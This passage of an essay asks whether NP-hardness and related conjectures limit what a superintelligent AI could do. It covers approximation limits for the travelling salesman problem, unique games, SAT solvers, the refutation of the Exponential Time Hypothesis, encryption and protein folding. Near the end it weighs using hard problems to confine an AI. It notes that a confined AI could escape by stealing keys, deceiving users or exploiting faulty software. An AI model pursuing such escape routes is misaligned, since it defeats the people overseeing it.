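But knowing that a problem is NP-hard doesn't tell us how far one solver can outperform another. A programmer using Held and Karp's method can find the shortest tour of a few dozen stops, while the team that solved the Korean bars problem found the shortest tour of 81,998. Adams also says that hard problems arise often enough in natural settings to confine an AI, but he doesn't estimate how often natural instances of those problems are hard. The maps that people have tried to solve suggest that many are not. Anyone who wanted to confine an AI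 with an NP-hard problem would have to find instances that resist every method, and also make sure that the AI couldn't reach its goal without solving them.

### What an algorithm can guarantee

The search that found the World TSP tour gives no useful guarantee of how good its tour would be on another map. Computer scientists express such guarantees as an approximation ratio, a limit on the factor by which an algorithm's answer can be worse than the best one. A ratio of 3/2 for the travelling salesman problem means that the tour is never more than 50% longer than the shortest one.

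Nicos Christofides achieved this ratio in 1976 for distances that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third. His algorithm first joins all the cities with the shortest network of links. This network can't be longer than the best tour, because removing one link from that tour leaves a network that still joins all the cities.

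Some cities in the network have an odd number of links. The algorithm joins these cities in pairs with extra links, keeping the total length of the extra links as short as possible. That total is at most half the length of the best tour. To see why, take the best tour and skip every city with an even number of links in the network, which can't make the tour longer. Taking alternate links of the shortened tour gives two ways of pairing the odd cities, and the shorter one is at most half the length of the best tour. With the extra links added, every city has an even number of links, so the salesman can follow each link once and return to the start, skipping cities he has already visited. His route is at most 1½ times as long as the best tour.

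This guarantee stood for over 40 years. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan then reduced the ratio by a little over 10⁻³⁶, as *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* (2025) recounts. The best ratio is still only just below 3/2 − 10⁻³⁴, according to *Constant-Factor Approximations for the Biased Traveling Salesman Problem and Its Path Variant* (2026). On a tour of 10,000 km, an improvement of 10⁻³⁴ is less than a trillionth of the width of a proton, so their result is important because it showed that 3/2 was not the limit.

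Nobody knows the smallest error that a polynomial-time method can guarantee, but if P ≠ NP, it lies between about 0.9% and 50%. Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2025), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, proved that guaranteeing a tour less than 111/110 times the length of the shortest one is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method that always came within 0.9% of the shortest tour would prove that P = NP. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites computer code, to find a small network that makes part of a tour behave like an equation. Earlier researchers had slowly raised the bound from 5381/5380 to 117/116.

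Another 2026 result concerns the special case in which the distance between two cities is the number of links between them in a network. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowered the guaranteed ratio for this case from 7/5 to 89/64, or about 1.391, the first improvement in 14 years. Many researchers suspect that the shortest tour is never more than 4/3 times the lower bound from linear programming, but no one has proved it even for such networks.

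Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved in 1976 that, if the distances are arbitrary, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a constant factor of the shortest unless P = NP. Suppose an algorithm could always find a tour at most r times as long as the shortest, where r could be 2 or a million. It could then be used to decide whether any network of n nodes contains a tour that uses only its links, which is an NP-hard question. Let the distance between linked nodes be 1 and between all others rn + 1. If the network contains such a tour, the shortest has length n, so the algorithm must return one no longer than rn, which can't include any of the long distances. If it doesn't, every tour must include a long distance, so the algorithm's result answers the question. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) proves that the impossibility remains even if the algorithm also receives predictions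 about the best tour with an arbitrarily small error.

The impossibility depends on the ban on visiting a city twice. Air fares often break the triangle inequality, because changing planes can be cheaper than flying direct. But a traveller who can pass through the same airport again can treat the cost of the cheapest route between two cities as the distance between them. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so Christofides's guarantee applies as long as fares are the same in both directions.

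### The PCP theorem and unique games

Proofs that good approximations are impossible usually start from the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in the 1990s. The theorem states that the evidence for any yes-answer to a problem in NP can be written in a form that a checker can test by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts correct evidence, and if the answer is no, it rejects whatever it receives at least half the time.

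This matters for approximation because each random choice amounts to a condition on a few bits. If the answer is yes, some evidence satisfies all the conditions, and if it is no, nothing satisfies more than half. An algorithm that always satisfied more than half of the conditions whenever all can be satisfied would therefore distinguish yes from no. *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) states that the theorem implies such constraint problems are NP-hard to approximate beyond some ratio below 1.

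Sometimes that ratio is easy to reach. If every condition in a 3-SAT problem involves three different variables, setting the variables by coin tosses satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fixed fraction is NP-hard, even when some assignment satisfies every condition, so no polynomial-time method can do it unless P = NP.

For other problems, the PCP theorem left a gap between the best algorithm and the proved limit. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that always achieves at least 0.878 of the maximum. It assigns each node an arrow from the centre of a sphere, arranges the arrows so that those of linked nodes point as far apart as possible, and divides them with a random plane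 through the centre. If the arrows of two linked nodes are at an angle θ (in radians), the plane separates them with probability θ/π, while the arrangement counts the link as (1 − cos θ)/2. The probability is never less than 0.878 times that count, which gives the guarantee.

The best hardness proof for Max-Cut, however, ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, according to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026). To close gaps like this, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002. In a unique game, a player gives each node of a network one of a fixed number of colours. Each link has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other, and the player tries to satisfy as many rules as possible. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives the formal definition.

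If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. The player tries each colour for one node, and the rules determine the colours of all the nodes connected to it. Khot conjectured that the task becomes hard when even a few rules have to fail. His conjecture states that for any small fraction ε, given enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a game in which some colouring satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from one in which no colouring satisfies more than ε. If ε is 1%, some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the rules in the first game, and none satisfies more than 1% in the second.

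An OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and the company released the proof in October 2026 with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof gives a polynomial-time way to turn any 3-SAT problem into a unique game with the required gap. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the proof had already led three computer scientists to rush out a milestone result of their own. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson recounts that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found that OpenAI's proof used a completely new kind of code.

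Researchers showed in 2007 that, if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any fixed ratio for Max-Cut above Goemans and Williamson's 0.878 is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The same OpenAI release also contains a direct proof of this result that doesn't use the conjecture. The conjecture has similar consequences for many other constraint problems.

Another direct proof concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing as few nodes as possible so that every link has at least one chosen end. A simple method is to take any link with no chosen end, choose both its ends, and repeat. Every valid solution contains at least one end of each link taken, so the method never chooses more than twice the minimum. OpenAI's model proved that guaranteeing any fixed multiple of the minimum below two is NP-hard.

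| Problem | Best guarantee in polynomial time | Impossible to guarantee unless P = NP |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling salesman, triangle inequality | Just under 3/2 | Below 111/110 |
| Travelling salesman, arbitrary distances | No constant ratio | Any constant ratio |
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | Any fixed ratio above 0.878 |
| Vertex Cover | 2 | Any fixed ratio below 2 |

These results strongly support the sceptics. If P ≠ NP, a method anyone can learn in a minute already has the best constant guarantee for Vertex Cover that even a superintelligence could achieve in polynomial time. Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that nothing in the release brings P versus NP closer to a solution, so the limits remain conditional. They also apply only to guarantees that cover every input. An agent could still do better on particular inputs, or spend exponential time on small ones.

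An AI system's proof of the conjecture, which specialists had pursued for over twenty years, counts against Naam's argument. Gwern's list of computationally hard tasks includes theorem proving, but that general hardness didn't prevent success on this instance. Fortnow adds, however, that the model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received.

### The value of the last fraction of a percent

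Gwern answers the last steps of Naam's argument by arguing that small advantages can matter a great deal in competition. A chess program that scores 94% in single games against Magnus Carlsen would win about 99.8% of five-game matches against him. A shipping company that removed the last 1 or 2% of inefficiency from its planning would gain a major advantage, because its profit is only a few per cent of revenue.

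Gwern gives no source for the 1 or 2%, but the reasoning is sound. If a carrier spends 30% of its revenue on driving and keeps 3% as profit, shortening its routes by 1% saves 0.3% of revenue and raises its profit by a tenth. But if its routes were already as good as the World TSP tour, it could shorten them by at most 0.047%, which would raise its profit by less than half a per cent. The first improvement could decide a price war, but changes in the price of fuel would probably outweigh the second.

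Errors in the data also limit the value of a perfect answer. The Korean tour is the shortest according to estimated walking times, and 0.05% of 178 days is about two hours. The walker's pace, traffic lights and weather would surely make a larger difference, so nobody could be confident that the optimal tour would be faster to walk than one estimated to take 0.05% longer.

A superintelligence could therefore improve very little on the best existing software at finding a short tour between fixed points. This fits the sceptics' conclusion, but the room for improvement is small because people have nearly solved the problem in practice, whereas Naam's argument relies on its being too hard. A carrier would gain more from better traffic forecasts, a better-placed depot or a different allocation of parcels to vans, and the hardness of the travelling salesman problem doesn't show how much intelligence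 would help with those.

Approximation is no use when an almost correct answer is as useless as a wrong one. A chip designer who needs to know whether any input can make a circuit fail can't accept a check that covers 99.9% of inputs, because one of the others may cause a failure. Similarly, an attacker can't read an encrypted message with a key that has one wrong digit.

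## Satisfiability and encryption: how secure the assumption of hardness is

A chip designer looking for an input that makes a circuit fail has to determine whether the wires can take true-or-false values that obey every rule of the circuit and produce the failure. This is a satisfiability problem, and engineers routinely solve such problems exactly, although 3-SAT is NP-hard. An attacker can also write the search for a modern cipher's key as a satisfiability problem, often with fewer variables than the chip designer's, but no published program comes close to solving it. Nobody has proved that either search has to be slow. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the main assumptions about how hard satisfiability is, and in December two AI companies announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

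### How solvers search a formula

Here is a small 3-SAT problem with four variables, a, b, c and d, and eight conditions:

1. a or b or c
2. a or b or not c
3. a or not b or d
4. a or not b or not d
5. not a or c or d
6. not a or not c or d
7. not a or b or not d
8. not a or not b or not c

Condition 2, for example, holds if a is true, b is true or c is false. The variables have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings, and only one meets all eight conditions: a, b and d true, and c false. Anyone can check this setting in a few seconds. A ninth condition, "not a or not b or c", would rule it out and leave no solution. Proving that there is no solution would require accounting for all 16 settings, not just checking one.

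The standard solvers for industrial problems use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. "Clause" is the technical word for a condition. Suppose the solver guesses that a and b are false. Condition 1 then forces c to be true, which breaks condition 2. A simple search would go back and change its last guess. A CDCL solver first works out why the guesses failed. Conditions 1 and 2 can't both hold unless a or b is true, so it adds "a or b" to the list. With a still false, this new condition forces b to be true, condition 3 then forces d to be true, and condition 4 fails. Conditions 3 and 4 together imply "a or not b", and combining that with "a or b" leaves just "a", so a must be true.

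The solver has now established that a is true in every solution, so it can ignore the eight settings in which a is false. If it next tries setting c to false, condition 5 forces d to be true, condition 7 forces b to be true, and every condition holds.

Short learned conditions help most. A condition with ten variables rules out about a thousandth of all settings, whatever values the other variables have.

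### Industrial formulas and random ones

CDCL solvers can solve many industrial formulas with millions of variables, and much of this success probably comes from how engineers design systems. In a chip formula, for example, most variables stand for wires whose values follow from a few others, so guessing one value can settle thousands more. Each part of a chip also interacts with only a few other parts, so conflicts tend to have local causes, and the solver can learn short conditions that it can reuse.

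This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A reader's comment under Aaronson's *Introducing some British people to P vs. NP* quotes Donald Knuth, who wrote a standard work on algorithms, as calling the theoretical understanding of these solvers "still far from adequate". Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) note in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* that some formulas that arise in practice also make solvers run for exponential time.

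Random formulas have no such structure. To make one, a researcher picks three variables at random for each condition and puts "not" in front of each with probability one half. With few conditions per variable, nearly every formula has many solutions, and a solver soon finds one. With many conditions per variable, nearly every formula has none, and the solver reaches contradictions sooner. The change from solvable to unsolvable happens at about 4.27 conditions per variable, and the hardest formulas lie near that ratio. A random formula with a few hundred variables can take a CDCL solver longer than an industrial formula with a million.

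Near the critical ratio, simple statistics don't reveal whether a formula has a solution. Any given setting meets a random condition with probability 7/8, so a formula with 300 variables and 1,281 conditions has on average

2³⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹²⁸¹ ≈ 10¹⁶

solutions. Yet roughly half of such formulas have no solution at all, because a minority with enormous numbers of solutions raises the average.

Part of this difficulty has been proved without relying on unproven assumptions. Combining two conditions to eliminate a variable, as the solver did with c in the example, is called resolution. When a CDCL solver reports that a formula has no solution, its learned conditions amount to a proof by resolution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas with a fixed number of conditions per variable, high enough to make them unsatisfiable, almost always require exponentially long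 resolution proofs. Tuning therefore cannot make CDCL fast on large formulas of this kind.

The theorem doesn't restrict methods that use other kinds of reasoning. In 2002 the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina adapted a technique from the study of disordered magnets and found solutions to random formulas with about a million variables, at ratios just below the critical one. Their method can't show that a formula has no solution, but for formulas that have one, this new idea improved solvers far more than faster computers could have.

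### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A computer can solve even the worst formulas without trying all 2ⁿ settings of n variables. In any condition with three variables, either the first entry is true, or the first is false and the second is true, or the first two are false and the third is true. These cases leave n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 variables to set. Splitting repeatedly in this way takes about 1.84ⁿ steps.

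According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer improved this to about 1.618ⁿ steps in 1985. By 2019 the best methods took about 1.328ⁿ steps, or 1.307ⁿ with random choices (Gaspers, 2019, *Exponential Time Hypothesis*). Since 1.307ⁿ equals 2^(0.386n), the best method could handle about 2.6 times as many variables as trying every setting could in the same number of steps. But the work still grew by a fixed percentage with every extra variable.

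In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. This is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A stronger version states that as the conditions in a formula are allowed to get longer, the best possible number of steps gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ.

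ETH is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still be true if 3-SAT took, say, 2^√n steps. Researchers adopted it because it let them prove more. For example, the obvious way to find k people who all know each other in a network of n people is to try every group of k, which takes about n^k steps. If ETH is true, no method can do fundamentally better, because the exponent must always grow in proportion to k. Researchers derived hundreds of such results from ETH. The evidence for it was mostly that decades of work on faster algorithms had never disproved it.

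### The refutation of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic published a separate refutation within a day. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model produced 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process, about as much text as a hundred novels. Both results come with proofs in Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

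The new algorithms solve 3-SAT in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides a constant factor, and a further factor grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for large enough n it falls below cn for every c above zero. This contradicts ETH and also its stronger version, which implies ETH.

Both algorithms count solutions instead of looking for one. Each condition has the value 1 if a setting meets it and 0 if not. The product of these values is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other setting, so the sum of the products over all settings is the number of solutions. In the example with four variables, fifteen products are 0 and one is 1.

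A computer can do this sum in pieces. It treats the formula as a network with conditions as nodes and shared variables as links. Additional nodes force every copy of a variable to have the same value (*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, 2026). The computer merges nodes into clusters and stores a table for each cluster, with one entry for every combination of values on the links that leave it. A cluster with 10 outgoing links needs 1,024 entries, and one with 100 needs about 10³⁰. The sum is quick if the network is a long chain, because the clusters always have few outgoing links. In a densely connected network, however, every order of merging eventually produces a cluster whose number of outgoing links grows in proportion to n, so the size of its table grows exponentially.

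Anthropic's algorithm avoids this by using many orders of merging at once. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how it works. The algorithm sorts the nodes into groups with links between every pair. For some of these links, it takes the requirement that both ends match and rewrites it as an exact sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. Each term has its own order of merging that takes little computation. The algorithm merges groups term by term, then applies the same procedure to the smaller network.

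Each level of this procedure squares the number of groups that the algorithm can handle and multiplies the exponent by a constant, which is 1/√2 in the version that Majdoddin analyses. If one starts from two groups, j levels can handle K = 2^(2^j) groups and reduce the exponent by a factor of

(1/√2)^j = 1/√(2^j) = 1/√(log₂ K).

The number of groups can grow as a power of the formula's size, so log K is proportional to log n, which produces the √log n in the bound. The log log n comes from an earlier step called sparsification, which replaces a formula that has many conditions with a collection of formulas that have only a few conditions per variable.

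### Why solvers will not use the new algorithm

The new exponent is n multiplied by a factor that shrinks extremely slowly. The table ignores the hidden constant and uses base-2 logarithms.

| Variables, n | Factor multiplying n |
|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 1 billion | 0.90 |
| 10⁸⁰, about the number of atoms in the observable universe | 0.49 |
| 2^10,000 | 0.13 |

At a million variables, the number of steps falls from 2^1,000,000 to about 2^967,000, which is a huge saving but too small to help in practice. The older random method has a constant factor of 0.386. Even if the new algorithm's hidden constant were 1, it would overtake the older method only at about 2^560 variables.

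The true constants are much worse. Majdoddin reports that, according to Anthropic's own paper, its bound beats trying every setting only when log m is greater than 8,000, where m is the number of conditions. That means m has more than 2,400 digits if the logarithm is base 2, and even more if it is natural. Majdoddin then improved the algorithm and compared it with the best known methods. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many conditions as variables, the crossover fell from 2^33,858 conditions to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates a crossover of 2^(8.6 billion) variables, and argues that no algorithm built like Anthropic's can win below about 2^6,000.

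OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that even its better version tries every setting on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions, and no computer could store a larger input. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will beat CDCL.

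Fortnow also points out, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that the new algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating the problem into 3-SAT takes too many variables. If the translation takes about n log n variables, the figure that *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* gives for connectedness, the new bound has an exponent of roughly n √log n log log n. That is larger than n, so going through 3-SAT would be slower than existing methods. Speeding up every problem in NP this way would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, even n^0.01.

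Most of the theory built on ETH also survives in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm for 3-SAT has an exponent as small as n raised to a fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, because for large n, dividing n by √log n reduces it less than dividing it by any fixed power of n would. For the travelling salesman problem with cities on a flat map, ETH ruled out every algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

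The refutation of ETH shows the risk of inferring a limit on superintelligence from a hardness conjecture. For 27 years ETH looked like a good reason to think that no agent, however intelligent, could solve 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps, until an AI model found an algorithm that does so. People had made nearly all the failed searches for a faster method, so those failures are weaker evidence of hardness than they seemed. It is just as risky to expect a theoretical breakthrough to bring practical power. Although ETH was false, engineers still cannot solve any formula that was out of reach in September 2026.

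### P versus NP after the refutation

P versus NP remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), written on 3 December, Fortnow says he still believes P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether from a person or a machine. He thinks researchers have no good way to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network of reasonable size. A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, once looked similarly hopeless because a proof had to cover every possible arrangement. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it.

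Fortnow's view of the mathematics deserves more weight than his forecast of what AI will prove. He admitted in November that less than five years earlier he had failed to imagine AI models finding proofs for him.

He also distinguishes the formal question of whether P equals NP from the practical one. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, much like the new algorithm for 3-SAT, or P could differ from NP while solvers and neural networks do well on nearly every problem people care about. In either case, an agent could not infer from the formal answer how well it could do on a particular formula.

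### Encryption and average-case hardness

Cryptographers design ciphers to be hard to break, whereas most computational problems are hard by accident. NP-hardness is not enough to make a cipher secure, because it concerns only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but these could be so rare that nobody encounters one. A cipher would be worthless if an attacker could easily find 99% of its keys, even if finding the other 1% were as hard as any problem in NP. Cryptographers therefore need average-case hardness, meaning that almost every key drawn at random is hard to find.

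Cryptographers also need a way to create a hard problem together with its solution, because the intended reader has to be able to decrypt the message. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher that used subset sum, the NP-hard problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. To let the intended reader decrypt, they started with a list for which the problem is easy and disguised it. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise. Subset sum is still NP-hard, but the lists that Merkle and Hellman's method produced were not hard cases.

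Modern cryptography instead assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse for nearly all randomly chosen inputs. If they exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown the converse. Impagliazzo pointed out in 1995 that P might differ from NP even if hard problems almost never came up, or if they did come up but nobody could create them along with their solutions. The usual kinds of encryption would then be impossible.

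The problems behind widely used ciphers are probably not NP-hard. RSA, a common method of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. If factoring were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have short, checkable evidence for its no-answers as well as its yes-answers, which few researchers believe. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, so governments want users to switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on other problems.

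Some of the replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that for certain lattice problems, random cases are as hard as the worst cases of a related problem. NP-hardness does not provide this link between worst and average cases. However, the related problem requires only a rough approximation, and nobody has shown that finding one is NP-hard.

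### The scale of a 128-bit key

If an attacker can only guess keys, encryption can withstand any foreseeable increase in computing power. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe, though on average the attacker would find the key halfway through. A machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years to try every key. The defender can offset a billionfold increase in the attacker's speed by adding 30 bits to the key, which takes very little extra computation.

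Encryption is probably the sceptics' best practical example. A person with an ordinary phone can keep a message secret from an attacker with vastly more computing power. A wrong guess usually doesn't tell the attacker whether the next one should be higher or lower.

But greater intelligence might find a method that avoids guessing. The most common cipher with 128-bit keys is AES, and nobody has proved that guessing is close to the best attack on it. In 2011 researchers published an attack that takes about a quarter as many steps as trying every key, which makes no practical difference. People trust AES because many skilled researchers have tried to break it and found nothing much better than guessing. The evidence for ETH is of the same kind.

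One cipher, the one-time pad, has an unconditional proof of secrecy. Its key is random, as long as the message, and never used twice. If the encrypted message has ten letters, every possible ten-letter original matches it under exactly one key, and all keys are equally likely. The encrypted text therefore reveals nothing about the original except its length, so even an agent with unlimited computing power couldn't read it without the key. Few people use the method, because sender and receiver first have to exchange a secret key as long as all their messages combined.

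### Weaknesses found in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found flaws in some of the cryptography that keeps the internet secure. The flaws are in the mathematics itself. The companies reported them to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

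Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed a discovery of this kind. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He said the NCSC had learned of it from the US National Security Agency. On 2 December, the American agency had warned of discoveries by AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI say it was referring to theirs. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat either and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC still urged organisations to act on its existing timetable for switching to post-quantum cryptography.

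Neither the companies nor the NCSC named the algorithms or said how much easier an attack has become. Whitehouse also declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, so outsiders can't tell whether the models made a hypothetical attack somewhat easier or removed most of the protection.

The companies say the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, because these use different mathematics. But the new standards also depend on unproved assumptions. On 30 November Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack on the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Whitehouse said the discovery he was confirming concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark" as that research.

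The findings also count against Keith Adams's suggestion that engineers could use hard problems to confine an AI, the way cryptographers use them to protect messages. Two companies' models have now helped to find weaknesses in problems that experts had chosen for their hardness. People may be unable to judge in advance whether a problem will withstand analysis by the AI it is meant to confine. The idea isn't hopeless, since no break has been reported in some of the problems the models examined, and a one-time pad would still work. But attackers usually bypass encryption by stealing keys, deceiving users or exploiting faulty software, and a confined AI could try the same.

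### What an efficient method for NP would add

Fortnow suggested in November that, apart from breaking codes, there are fewer and fewer things P = NP would let anyone do that they can't already do by other means. Solvers handle industrial formulas, approximation is good enough for most planning, and AI models now prove theorems that he once thought would require an efficient algorithm for NP. If he is right, the hardness of NP limits an intelligent agent very little outside cryptography.

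His own post of 3 December makes this harder to accept. He writes that P = NP, with an efficient algorithm, would "optimize everything" and lead to cures for diseases. He adds that AI already provides some of this and that P = NP would accelerate it. The two posts are compatible if the remaining benefit is mostly speed, though a large speedup would still be a large benefit.

Such an algorithm would also give definite answers where present methods often can't. It could find a design flaw in any chip or show that there is none, whereas today's solvers sometimes run out of time. OpenAI's model failed on most of the mathematics problems it was given, and we can't tell from those failures whether the problems have short proofs. An efficient algorithm for NP would find a proof of reasonable length or show that none exists.

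## Protein folding: proved hard in general, largely predicted in practice

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Most proteins work only once the chain has folded into a particular three-dimensional shape, and cells need this folding to be fast and reliable. The shape largely determines what the protein can bind to, so drug designers want to predict it from the order of the amino acids, which is much easier to measure than the shape.

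Ramez Naam used folding as an example in his case against a rapid rise of AI, writing that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult" (quoted by Gwern). In 2020 an AI system predicted most of the structures in an international contest almost as accurately as laboratory experiments. The proofs that folding is hard are still correct, so they must be consistent with this success.

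### Levinthal's count

Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes, assuming ten settings at each of the about 300 places where it can rotate. Yet real proteins fold within seconds, and he estimated that a chain could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time.

Trying every possible shape would take a protein longer than the age of the universe, even on low estimates of the number of shapes. For a chain of 100 amino acids, Encyclopedia.pub gives estimates from 2¹⁰⁰ to 100¹⁰⁰ shapes, and puts the shortest possible time for a change of shape at about a picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). If each amino acid can take three positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At that speed, trying them all would take about 10²⁸ years, roughly a billion billion times the age of the universe. With the lowest estimate, it would still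 take 40 billion years.

This puzzle became known as Levinthal's paradox, though Levinthal himself proposed a solution. He thought that neighbouring parts of the chain quickly form stable pieces, which then guide the rest. To see how much this could help, suppose each of the 100 amino acids tries one of its three positions at random in every round and stays put once it is right. On average, a third of the remaining errors disappear each round, and fewer than one is left after 12 rounds. Real amino acids don't lock into place so neatly, but Rose, in *Protein folding*, credits Robert Zwanzig and colleagues with showing that a suitable bias towards the right positions is enough to remove the paradox. Biophysicists picture the possible shapes of a natural protein as a funnel, in which most changes that lower the energy also bring the chain closer to its final shape.

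Levinthal also doubted that the final shape always has the lowest energy. It only has to be stable enough to survive ordinary disturbances. His group studied a bacterial enzyme that, once formed, stayed intact up to 90 °C. A mutant version was just as stable but could form only below 37 °C. If the molecule always found its most stable shape, the mutant should also have formed at higher temperatures. Levinthal traced the slow step in forming the enzyme to the joining of its two halves and concluded that, at least in that case, the order of events matters. He added that a random chain of 150 amino acids would probably not settle into a single shape.

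### Hardness proofs for folding on a grid

The hardness proofs concern a simplified model in which a protein is a string of beads on a grid. Each bead is either H, which repels water, or P, which doesn't. Neighbouring beads in the string occupy neighbouring points of the grid, and no two beads share a point. The energy falls by one unit for every pair of H beads that sit next to each other on the grid without being neighbours in the string. Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?* gives the smallest interesting example, the string HPPH. Its energy is 0 when it is straight and −1 when it is bent into a square, which brings the two H beads together.

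A string of 100 beads has about 10⁴² possible shapes on a flat grid. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding a string's lowest energy is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved the same for a flat grid. They showed how to turn any network into a string of beads that can reach a certain energy only if the network contains a tour through all its nodes. A fast method for folding every string would therefore also quickly decide whether any network contains such a tour, a problem closely related to the travelling salesman problem.

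If P ≠ NP, these proofs rule out any polynomial-time method that finds the exact minimum for every string, including strings designed to encode a difficult network. They don't show that such strings are common, or that any of them resembles a protein in a living cell.

An approximate minimum doesn't help much here. *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model* (Hart and Istrail, 1995) gives a fast method that always achieves at least three-eighths of the greatest possible number of H contacts. A delivery company can use a route that is slightly too long, but a fold with only three-eighths of the maximum contacts may look nothing like the real protein. To succeed, researchers had to find what made natural proteins easier than the worst case.

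### AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 contest

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP. The organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just worked out but not released, or will soon work out. Teams receive only the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The hardest category contains proteins with no detectable resemblance to any known structure. The organisers choose difficult targets, so a randomly chosen new structure would usually be easier to predict than most of them.

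The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and measure the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages. Through most of the 2010s, winning scores in the hardest category were about 30 to 50.

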